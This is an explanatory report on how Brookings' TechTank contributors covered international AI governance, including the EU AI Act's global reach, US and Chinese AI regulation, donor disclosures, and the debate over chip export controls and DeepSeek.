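# How Brookings' TechTank covered international AI governance and the EU AI Act

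## What is TechTank, and which rules was it writing about?

TechTank is the technology policy blog and podcast of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a public policy think tank in Washington. It covers subjects from hospital cybersecurity to professional football. In the 2020s, several contributors wrote about the international governance of artificial intelligence, including the European Union's AI Act, China's AI rules and American competition with China. They also followed efforts to find areas of agreement through the G7 group of large democracies, the United Nations and a series of AI summits.

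### The blog and the podcast

Darrell West, a political scientist and the center's founding director, started the blog and was its editor-in-chief. Joshua Bleiberg was managing editor, and the writers were the center's scholars and invited academics. West wrote in Brookings' *Announcing TechTank* that he planned to follow science and technology policy and its effects on health care, education, economic development, innovation and governance. His premise was that government policy can either stifle or strengthen the benefits of new technology.

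The announcement is undated but seems to be from early 2014. Cameron Kerry, one of the first contributors, had joined Brookings the previous December, and Brookings' *TechTank Blog Launches* advertised an event for the coming March 13. According to Benjamin Wittes in *Welcome TechTank*, Kerry's first post was about digital trade and the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a trade deal that the United States and the EU were then negotiating.

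The podcast began in August 2020. *Introducing TechTank* (Turner Lee and West, 2020) presented it as a joint project with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Nicol Turner Lee, who by then directed the center, hosted it with West, and both were also co-editors-in-chief of TechTank. They planned a mix of roundtables and one-on-one interviews. The first episode, released a few months after the police killing of George Floyd, was on racial bias in technology. Its guests included Tom Wheeler, who appears often in the AI coverage. Episodes come out every two weeks. By September 2025, Turner Lee was introducing the show as a Brookings podcast, without mentioning Lawfare (Brookings, *How the NFL is using technology to improve performance*, 2025).

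In October 2026, Brookings' *TechTank* page still carried most of the wording of West's statement of purpose from the launch. The posts below it included ones on how countries evaluate AI models, the global governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and advertising in ChatGPT.

### Who wrote the AI coverage

Alex Engler, a former fellow at the center, wrote about the EU AI Act while European legislators were still debating the draft. He had worked on the Act in Berlin and Brussels as a visiting scholar, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's page on him.

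Kerry leads the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. Brookings' *CTI welcomes two new fellows* (2023) describes the forum as a regular dialogue in which senior officials meet experts from industry, civil society and universities to look for ways to cooperate on AI regulation, standards and research. Kerry's co-authors on the forum's papers include Brooke Tanner, a research analyst, and Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI and Emerging Technology Initiative. Tabassi spent more than 25 years in the civil service, and her Brookings profile credits her as lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency.

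Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, according to his Brookings profile, and led its adoption of net neutrality rules. Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist, joined the center in 2023 to study AI governance in emerging markets. She has since left, and her Lawfare page lists her as the founder of Technecultura and an AI policy advisor at the United Nations. John Villasenor, a nonresident senior fellow, teaches electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles.

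These people speak for themselves and sometimes disagree with one another. Brookings attaches a notice to its publications that each one represents only its authors' views. Positions on the EU AI Act or any other subject therefore belong to individual authors, such as Engler or Wheeler, and TechTank has none of its own.

This report relies first on TechTank pieces, meaning posts listed on the TechTank page and episodes of the podcast. It also uses other Brookings publications, labeled "Brookings work", when they contain the full version of a TechTank author's argument. For example, Engler set out one of his main arguments in a brief commentary, *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, but most of the reasoning is in the full report it summarizes, *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*. The label also covers commentary without a confirmed TechTank listing,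 which includes both of Engler's pieces.

### The donors

Some of the companies with the most at stake in AI regulation give money to Brookings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings piece by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, ends with a disclosure that lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as "general, unrestricted donors to the Brookings Institution", meaning that they do not tie their gifts to a particular project. The disclosure also states that the findings are solely the authors' own and that no donation influenced them.

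The list of companies changes from piece to piece. Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, disclosed Google, Amazon and Meta in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). Wheeler disclosed only Google and Meta in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). In all three pieces, the disclosure covers whichever of the four companies the text mentions, which probably explains the difference. A shorter list is therefore not evidence that a company had stopped giving.

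Brookings publishes the size of gifts in ranges, and the amounts vary considerably. Between July and December 2022, Microsoft gave $2 million or more and Google gave $500,000 to $999,999, according to Brookings (2023). In the same months of 2023, Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave $2 million or more, according to Brookings (2024). For July 2024 to June 2025, Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon at $500,000 to $999,999, Meta at $250,000 to $499,999 and Microsoft at $100,000 to $249,999. It does not list Google, and Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously. In the next half-year, Google.org and Amazon each gave $500,000 to $999,999, according to Brookings (2026).

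The chip companies Qualcomm and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, also donated, and appear in lower brackets of the *Honor Roll*. Their donations matter for the writing on China because export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, directly affect the chip business.

None of this is evidence that a donor shaped a particular argument, and some of the writing goes against the donors' interests. Wheeler and Baer called in their piece for an expert federal agency with power over "Big AI", their name for a group of firms that includes three of the four donors. A disclosure would not show a subtler effect on which topics scholars choose or how forcefully they argue, so readers have to judge the arguments on their merits.

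### Three ways to regulate AI

Contributors repeatedly discussed the EU, American and Chinese approaches to AI governance. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, groups the EU and China together as governments that chose to regulate AI, though in different ways. It contrasts them with the United States and others, which chose policy tools that they believe will do more for innovation.

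The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under EU law, a regulation like this one binds companies directly, without each member state having to pass its own law. The law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2025) trace the Act's core to European product safety law in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. Under that system, a manufacturer has to show that a product such as a medical device meets certain requirements before selling it, and private standards organizations work out the technical details. The Act applies the same idea to AI and sorts systems by the risk of their use.

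The top category covers uses that the Act bans outright. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life.

High-risk systems are legal, but they come with the heaviest duties. Some are parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, cars and elevators. Others belong to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants is a typical case. Engler went through what the draft Act would ask of the developers of such systems, and the same main duties are in the final law:

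- run a process for managing risks, and meet standards for the data
- document the system and keep automatic records of what it does
- tell users how it works
- make human oversight possible, and go on monitoring the system once it is in use

For many of the listed uses, developers certify their own compliance. The EU has put these high-risk duties off by 16 months.

Transparency duties are much lighter. A company with a customer service chatbot on its website must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and for an ordinary chatbot that is the only requirement. The transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Engler pointed out that a chatbot advising people on whether they qualify for a loan could count as high-risk. The duties depend on what the system does, so the same technology can face light duties in one use and heavy ones in another. There are no new duties for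 most everyday software that uses AI, such as spam filters.

This sorting by use is hard to apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, because they have so many uses. Legislators added separate provisions for them late in the drafting, and Kaminski and Selbst note that these depart from the product safety framework. Developers of such models must, for example, publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, drawn up with help from the European Commission's new AI Office, to show that they comply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Week in AI Governance* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral had committed to sign the code, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and Meta refused to sign.

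The United States has nothing like this at the federal level. In July 2026 Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, were still asking Congress to write a general AI statute. Federal agencies instead apply older laws in their own fields. A program that ranks job applicants, which Europe treats as a high-risk system with its own list of duties, falls under employment discrimination law in the United States. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, issued guidance in 2022 on how such tools can disadvantage people with disabilities. Even the agencies are not always sure how much authority they have over AI. In November 2020 the White House budget office told them to review their powers over it. When Engler checked, well past the deadline, only the Department of Health and Human Services had published a thorough answer.

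The rest of the American model is largely voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including all four of the Brookings donors, promised the White House, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release. President Biden followed in October with an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes this as a turn from safety to "America First". (The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe.) The voluntary approach continued under Trump, who signed an order in June 2026 that sets up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out any mandatory license or preclearance.

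State governments are less reluctant than Congress to regulate AI. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted about 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures and a little over 300 in Congress. Most bills never become law, but California did enact SB 53, which includes rules on reporting AI incidents.

China has binding rules, as the EU does, but its regulators wrote them one technology at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the drafting and worked with other ministries. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see in a news or video feed, took effect in March 2022. Among other things, they give users the right to switch off personalized recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023 and require labels on content that could mislead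 the public. Interim measures on generative AI came that August, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and make providers responsible for what their models produce, including under the state's rules on political content. If a chatbot could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

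## Did contributors expect the EU AI Act to set rules for the world?

Contributors mostly did not expect this. Alex Engler, who gave the question the most attention, expected the Act to change how companies around the world build some products and websites, but he doubted it would become the global standard many European officials wanted.

### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect", which has a de facto and a de jure form. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because one process is simpler than several. Engler's example is the cookie consent notice, which many websites show to visitors from any country. In the de jure form, which often follows, other governments pass similar laws, partly because multinationals that have already adapted to the EU's rules lobby against conflicting ones. The EU's privacy law, the General Data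 Protection Regulation (GDPR), had both effects. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

In Bradford's theory, a large market is not enough to produce this effect. Companies must also be unable to move their business elsewhere easily, and it must be hard or expensive for them to separate what they sell in Europe from what they sell in other places. She calls the second condition "non-divisibility", and much of the argument about the AI Act depends on whether it is met.

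European policymakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly. They argued that European companies would adapt first and have a head start once other countries adopted the same rules. Engler pointed out that this works only if other countries do adopt them.

### Engler's forecast

In June 2022, while the draft was still being debated, Engler went through its main provisions in a Brookings report and asked how companies would respond to each one.

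He expected the strongest effect for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as cars and medical devices. Factories make these products in long, uniform runs, and he argued that a different version for other markets would need a separate production line with its own testing and safety process. He therefore expected many foreign manufacturers to build everything to EU requirements and to want their own governments to keep domestic law consistent with those requirements.

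But he did not think the EU would write those requirements alone. The European standards organizations that work out the details have cooperated closely with international standards bodies for decades. American makers of medical devices, Japanese makers of robotic arms, Chinese carmakers and their governments could all press their case through the international bodies.

For AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, Engler thought the Act's effect outside Europe would depend on whether the system was part of an international platform. LinkedIn's algorithms for placing job ads and finding candidates draw on one worldwide network of users. The company would struggle to isolate a European part, so changes it made for the EU would reach nearly all users. It would also find a second, conflicting set of rules very hard to follow, so Engler expected LinkedIn and its owner Microsoft,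 a Brookings donor, to fight such rules in other countries. He expected little effect outside Europe on software that runs on local data and deals with people individually.

Engler expected most websites to show everyone the notice that a chatbot is a machine, because it takes only one line of text and a separate chatbot for Europeans would make no sense. He was less sure about phone apps, because companies often make different versions for different countries anyway. He thought these notices might be among the Act's most visible effects abroad, though a minor one.

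### Would a separate European version pay?

For example, an American company that sells a heart monitor whose AI flags irregular rhythms already has to go through an EU safety assessment to sell it in Europe. The Act adds its high-risk duties, but the company has to do most of that work only once, however many monitors it sells. Making a separate European model would probably not pay, because it would save very little on the monitors sold elsewhere and the company would have to manufacture, test and update two products.

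Take an American company that sells software for ranking job applicants. It builds a new model for each client, and often for each type of job and each language, so its European versions are separate from the start. Much of the compliance cost also recurs with each model, because someone has to clean the data, test the results and oversee the system in use. If 20 of its 100 models were for European clients, following the Act everywhere would mean paying for that work on 80 models the Act does not cover. Engler expected a company like this to comply in Europe and follow only some of the rules elsewhere. It might keep automatic records for all its clients, since that feature costs little to reuse once it exists, but providing human oversight for all of them would be expensive.

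Some products fall in between. A multinational with a few employees in Europe may use one system to manage its whole staff. The system's vendor could follow the Act for all its customers or charge more for use in the EU. Engler did not claim to know which.

The weak point in the conveyor belt comparison is that the AI in a heart monitor is software too. Crum argues that companies can easily vary AI by market, even in a car or a medical device, because the hardware can stay the same. That is true of the code, but a second version of a medical algorithm also needs its own testing, and mistakes in it are serious. Engler's reasoning probably holds better for medical devices than for products whose software changes often and with less scrutiny.

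### Other views of the draft

A year before Engler's report, Mark MacCarthy and Kenneth Propp ruled out the most ambitious version of the Brussels effect in *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules*, a Brookings commentary first published on Lawfare. They predicted that the United States would not copy the Act's comprehensive structure or its system of assessments before sale. Instead, they thought it might negotiate a deal letting American companies certify themselves against the EU's criteria under US government supervision, and that regulators in fields such as finance and employment could agree to accept some of each other's assessments.

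They liked the draft's general structure but found surprising gaps in it. Providers that certified their own compliance would not have to publish a report. Nobody would have to tell people that an algorithm had sorted them for a job, a loan or a public benefit. Big Tech came out "virtually unscathed", because the draft did not treat the algorithms behind social media, search or online shopping as high-risk. Engler's LinkedIn example shows, however, that some platform algorithms would be high-risk if they help decide who gets a job.

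Joshua Meltzer and Aaron Tielemans (2022) were more confident about the Act's reach. In their Brookings policy brief, *The European Union AI Act*, they expected the Act to have a "demonstration effect" on policymakers abroad, which they also called the "Brussels effect." Engler used the latter term more narrowly, for what the market would push companies and governments to do, leaving aside the appeal of EU rules as a model. But he agreed that the Act would inspire similar laws, so the two forecasts are more similar than they first appear.

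Outside Brookings, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made a stronger case for the de facto effect. They expected the EU to write strict rules competently, which would make the rules easier to follow and enforce. Customers in other countries might see compliance as a sign of a trustworthy product. Companies would also have less reason to leave the European market, because demand for some products seemed unlikely to fall much if the rules raised prices.

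Engler also worried that EU rules could do harm outside Europe. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, wanted to impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI, even those who give their models away. In a TechTank piece, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), he argued that this was unnecessary because the Act would apply anyway once somebody used a model for hiring or another covered purpose. The Council offered an exemption to developers who banned misuse and managed to prevent it, but nobody can monitor a model after releasing it to the public. He feared that the threat of liability would discourage projects like Bloom, a language model that more than 900 researchers built with a French government supercomputer, and leave the field even more dependent on large technology companies. People outside Europe would have lost out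 too, because an open model that is never released is unavailable everywhere. The final Act gives open-source developers some of what he wanted by sparing them part of the paperwork, unless their models are among the most powerful.

### Comparing the two sides of the Atlantic

Engler's titles suggest that he changed his mind about the United States. In February 2022 he published the TechTank piece *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*. Fourteen months later, Brookings published his long comparison, *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*.

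The change is smaller than it sounds. The first piece was about a burst of regulatory activity under President Biden. The Federal Trade Commission had begun work on rules covering AI discrimination and fraud, and the housing department was reversing a policy that had shielded algorithms from discrimination claims. Five financial regulators were looking into how banks use AI. Engler thought the United States might even lead in many practical areas, since the EU would need years to set up and enforce its Act. But he already warned that shared ambition would not produce consistent rules, and recommended early work on common definitions to prevent conflicts.

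In April 2023, Engler compared EU and US AI policy in detail. He found that the principles in the draft Act overlapped almost perfectly with those in two American documents, the NIST risk framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. All three called for accuracy, safety, non-discrimination and privacy, among other things, but neither American document was binding. Engler also compared policies for eight kinds of AI and listed no US policy for four of them: chatbots, social media algorithms, e-commerce algorithms and generative models.

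He expected EU and US rules to differ most for AI used in decisions about people. The EU would have one set of requirements for all of these systems, while each US agency could enforce only the parts that its own statutes covered. As a general rule, he expected companies to apply EU requirements outside Europe if that cost less than running different development processes for different places. Many hiring and lending models were already specific to a country or language, which made conflicting laws less harmful for the moment but also made a Brussels effect less likely. For AI in physical products, he was more confident than he had been in 2022, and now thought it very likely that the United States would try to influence the EU's standards and then adopt them.

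New ways of building AI made compliance harder. Engler described a European developer who rents access to an American language model and adapts it to screen cover letters. The developer has to show that the adapted model is robust and explainable, but can reach the underlying model only through the American company's servers.

Engler mainly advised the United States to complete and carry out the AI plans that the White House had asked agencies for in 2020. Researchers at Stanford found that only five of 41 major agencies had produced one. The health department's plan listed 12 statutes that gave the department authority over AI. With plans like that from every agency, the government could see where it lacked power and where its rules were likely to clash with Europe's. Engler also wanted a legal framework for online platforms, on which the EU had passed two laws and Congress had passed none.

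He asked the EU to let requirements vary more between sectors. Accuracy and human oversight mean different things in a hiring tool and a credit model, so regulators would write better rules if they could adjust the details. They would also find it easier to match the work of an American agency in the same field. Because the 27 member states might each adjust the details differently, he proposed that national regulators and the European Commission make these decisions together.

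He also wanted the two sides to work together on standards, which would determine much of what the Act means in practice. He urged the EU to let outsiders help write the standards and to publish them for free, and he recommended regular exchanges between regulators in the same field.

The following month, Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI*, by a participant in the Forum for Cooperation on AI, went further. It argued that without a comprehensive approach at home, the United States had no model to offer other countries and could only react to theirs, especially the EU AI Act.

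### The Trade and Technology Council

Engler based his hopes for cooperation largely on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. Engler counted the council's three AI projects among its most concrete achievements. One produced a joint roadmap in December 2022, in which the two sides promised to develop common terms and ways of measuring trustworthy AI, coordinate on international standards and track emerging risks. Another tested technologies that let researchers analyze health data without exposing private details. The third was a joint study of AI's effects on jobs.

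Engler called the roadmap a sensible first step that committed neither side to much. The council's sixth ministerial meeting, held in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, was the last of Biden's presidency, and there does not seem to have been another since. The American policies that Engler had seen as moving toward Europe's also depended heavily on the president. After Trump's reelection, Crum writes, the US government identified closely with the interests of American technology companies and pushed back against EU enforcement. The backlash had been building for some time, and according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many in Washington had come to see Brussels as a hostile regulator of American firms.

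### The forecast at the end of 2026

Most of Engler's forecast remains untested because the EU has postponed the rules it mainly concerned. The European Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, and the amendments took effect in late July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They delayed the duties for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports. The duties for AI inside regulated products start in 2028, the year the Act will take full effect according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline updated in October 2026.

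The seller of hiring software and the maker of heart monitors can therefore both put off their decisions. In February 2022, Engler noted that most of the large GDPR fines had come four years after that law passed, and he warned that serious oversight of AI might take as long.

The transparency rules, which he expected to spread easily and matter little, have applied since August. One of them requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). It is too early to know how many companies will also mark content for users outside Europe.

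Critics disagree about whether the EU has loosened its rules too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warned that the turn toward deregulation could damage the EU's credibility as a source of norms. The delay gives some support to that worry, because a government thinking of copying the high-risk rules cannot yet see how they work in Europe.

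Few governments have copied the EU's AI rules so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Canada and Brazil as the major economies that had moved closest to the EU's approach. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Norway is bringing the Act into its own law, but this is weak evidence of a Brussels effect because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on EU market rules by treaty. Switzerland, which is outside that area, declined to copy the Act. CEPA does not rule out a revival of the effect, because politicians in a hurry after a scandal or a fatal accident involving AI might copy a law that already exists.

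In *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, gives a reason for the slow uptake. Europe's earlier digital laws dealt with services that a few large foreign companies dominated. Many governments now want AI companies of their own, with models trained in their own languages, and they are wary of rules that could hold those companies back. France and Germany have raised the same concern inside the EU.

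### Learning instead of copying

Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, thinks that people who look for copies of the Act overlook how it is likely to spread. He draws on experimentalist governance, a theory of what happens when several governments face the same problem but none knows the best solution or can set rules for the others. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows whatever seems to work. Their laws may grow more alike over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ. In this account, the EU learns as much from other countries as they do from it.

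Crum draws part of his evidence from the Act itself. Apart from the bans and a few transparency rules, it mostly sets out procedures and leaves the substance for later. It also combines two quite different systems, with national authorities supervising high-risk uses and the Commission's AI Office handling general-purpose models. Crum doubts that another country would copy all of this, though he thinks some might adopt parts, such as the bans.

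He also argues that AI lacks the network effects that made privacy rules spread. A social media platform gains value with each new user, but a business can switch AI models fairly easily. He expects a fragmented market in which companies adapt their products to each country. His argument extends Engler's point about hiring software to most uses of AI.

Engler's 2022 report did not cover general-purpose models, but his reasoning suggests a fairly strong Brussels effect for them. A developer trains one model and sells access to it around the world, so it tests for large-scale risks and summarizes the training data once per model, however many countries it sells to. Anthropic, Google and others signed the EU's code of practice, which is consistent with a Brussels effect, although some of these companies might have done much of the same testing anyway.

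Wide adoption of the Act would not necessarily advance the EU's goals. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law, which they consider too limited for the purpose. Countries that copied the Act would copy that weakness too. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sees good reasons to think that the Act will not become a global standard.

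## What did contributors say about China's rules and US competition with China?

Contributors wrote much more about competition with China than about Chinese law. The main dispute was over export controls. John Villasenor thought that strict limits on chip sales would hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own supply. Cameron Kerry later made a related complaint about limits on access to American AI models. The most detailed Brookings work on China's AI rules urged Western governments to learn from them, even though the rules include censorship.

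### What the Chinese rules require

China's rules on recommendation algorithms give users the right to delete their data and require companies to file information about their algorithms with a government registry. Platforms must also promote "positive" content that follows the Communist Party's line, and act against political activism, extravagance and excessive interest in celebrities. According to a Brookings comparison of European, American and Chinese policy published in late 2022, these provisions reach far beyond the internet because they spell out which behavior the government approves of. Companies might also find them hard to follow, since officials can interpret such broad terms arbitrarily.

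In addition to labels, the rules on deep synthesis require security assessments by providers and notice to anyone whose biometric information, such as a face or voice, is being edited, according to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws. The generative AI rules cover familiar concerns such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but they also require companies to "uphold core socialist values".

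In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, described information control as a central goal of all three measures. A later paper in the series, from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), traces the rules to arguments among mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies, rather than to party leaders alone. China has since added measures on labeling AI-generated content, on AI ethics and on services that imitate human personalities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

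### What could Western regulators learn?

The fullest discussion of these rules is Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (October 2023), probably by Mark MacCarthy. At the time, China had a working system, while the United States, Britain and the EU were still debating theirs. The author wanted Western officials to ask their Chinese counterparts about choices the West would soon have to make.

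One question was whether to license AI companies. In China, a company needs the regulator's approval before it offers a generative AI service to the public. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing in the United States at the time, but licensing tends to slow experiments and favor large, established companies. Three of the first five companies that China approved were startups, so the author thought China might have combined safety checks with competition, but five approvals are too few to tell.

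China's regulator had also narrowed its approval requirement. The April 2023 draft included companies that were only researching and developing AI, but the final version applied only to those serving the public. This spared laboratories a long wait for permission but left the regulator with less insight into how companies build models. Guidance from a Chinese standards body partly filled that gap by requiring that when a company builds its service on another model, that model be registered.

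China's draft rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. This was unrealistic for models trained on large amounts of internet text, and the final rules require only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The author suggested requiring accurate data only where the law already requires accurate results, an option China does not seem to have considered.

China had also made the provider liable for illegal content, even if another company trained the model. In the United States, it was unclear whether Section 230, which protects online companies from liability for what their users post, covered AI-generated text. The author left open whether China had got this right, and asked whether model developers, and users who deliberately get around the safeguards, should share the blame.

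China gave one agency a great deal of power over AI, while the United States and Britain left most of the work to specialized regulators, which know how banks or employers use the technology. China may have chosen this approach because the same agency already policed online content. If so, countries without that kind of censorship can learn little from it.

The author conceded that public talks could make Chinese censorship look more legitimate, and that the agency is partly a Communist Party body whose decisions may follow party priorities. To address this, the author proposed including other ministries and academic experts. That might widen the discussion but would not change who enforces the rules.

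### Is decoupling possible?

The 2022 comparison also warned about American trade policy. That August, the Commerce Department had stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its most advanced products to China. The author expected such restrictions to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency, and thought the internet might eventually split into Chinese, American and European systems with different rules.

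TechTank discussed US competition with China in a January 2023 episode, *Is economic decoupling possible for the United States?*. Decoupling means cutting back the trade and supply chains that tie two economies together. Darrell West's guests were Melanie Sisson, a national security scholar at Brookings, and Emily Weinstein, who studied US-China technology competition at Georgetown University. The discussion started from the pandemic, when shortages exposed the risks of making so many goods abroad. The US government was by then spending billions to bring chip manufacturing home, and the episode covered whether the country could become self-reliant and how that would affect existing systems.

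In *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*, Sisson, Brandt, Kreps and colleagues (2022) had already called for the US government to work with companies and other democracies to strengthen the American lead. Of the 25 TechTank episodes that Chartable lists from May 2022 to April 2023, this episode is the only one about competition with China.

### The AI diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced AI chips and models. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a Brookings commentary that Reason credits to Villasenor, criticizes the rule's chip provisions.

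The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained almost completely cut off. The other 150 or so faced quotas. A company from the first group could apply for a special status that let it put up to 25% of its computing power outside that group, but no more than 7% in any one country.

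For example, a cloud company with 100,000 identical chips could place 25,000 of them in the middle group. If it sent the maximum of 7,000 to each of three large markets, such as India and Brazil, it would have 4,000 left for almost 150 other countries. Villasenor expected most of those countries to get too few chips and look for suppliers outside the United States, some of them Chinese. American chip designers would then lose sales that pay for their next products. He also worried that the few companies with special status would grow close to their regulators and keep newcomers out.

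He wanted the new administration to shelve the rule and start again. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

### What did DeepSeek show?

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) describes R1 as the first model to publicly match OpenAI's o1, which works through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek had reported training an earlier model for just $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, the Nasdaq fell more than 3% in a day.

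Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), probably also by Villasenor, followed two days later. It described three weaknesses in the controls, two of them familiar. Smugglers sell restricted chips on a large black market, and Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries instead of buying chips. The third weakness was that scarcity encourages efficiency. American companies could improve their models by adding more chips, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to train a better model with less hardware. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

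The author therefore recommended staying ahead through domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation instead of "tripping up rivals". The argument depended on DeepSeek's claims about its costs, and the author acknowledged unproven suggestions that the company had used more computing power than it admitted.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, replied the next day in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). It called DeepSeek "a single data point" and argued that the controls had barely begun to work. Until October 2023, China could legally import the H800, a slightly weakened version of one of Nvidia's best chips, and DeepSeek had used it. The think tank expected the gap between the two countries to grow as American companies bought newer chips and Chinese stockpiles aged. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said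 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Liang's remark is strong evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek. They may also have pushed the company toward better methods, and the foundation accepted that they had. But anyone who learns an efficient method can use it, and a company with ten times as many chips can do more with it. The foundation compared such methods to a car that goes ten times as far on a tank of gas, which would make large oil reserves more valuable. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise rejected the idea that the controls had backfired and should be lifted.

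The two sides agreed about smuggling and rented computing power but drew opposite conclusions. The foundation wanted to close the gaps by extending the controls to remote access and giving the enforcement agency better tools. It also wanted to ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just within the limits.

The US government did restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. In July 2025, after its chief executive met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to approve sales again. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) continued Villasenor's line of argument and supported selling China capable chips, though not the best ones. The argument now focused on Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, instead of efficient training. Huawei's phones and other devices are common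 in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, so customers there might buy the whole system from Huawei if its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's. A shortage of American chips in China would give Huawei more reason to invest.

### The evidence in 2026

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China center, told a House committee in April 2026 that US chip export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but that he expected them to speed up China's chip development in the longer run. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he said the best Chinese models were still several months or more behind US models. He also said the controls had turned China's long-standing wish for its own chip industry into a national emergency program.

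Chinese designs made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. The shift is partly due to limits on what Nvidia could sell, so it is weak evidence of how good the Chinese chips are. Chan expected each Chinese chip to remain well behind Nvidia's best. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so they have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them together, which uses more electricity.

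Money also constrains Chinese companies. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. This makes it harder to attribute everything Chinese companies lack to export controls. Chan thought they had kept up through efficient design, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Because they used several of these methods at once, their success does not show how much scarcity alone contributed.

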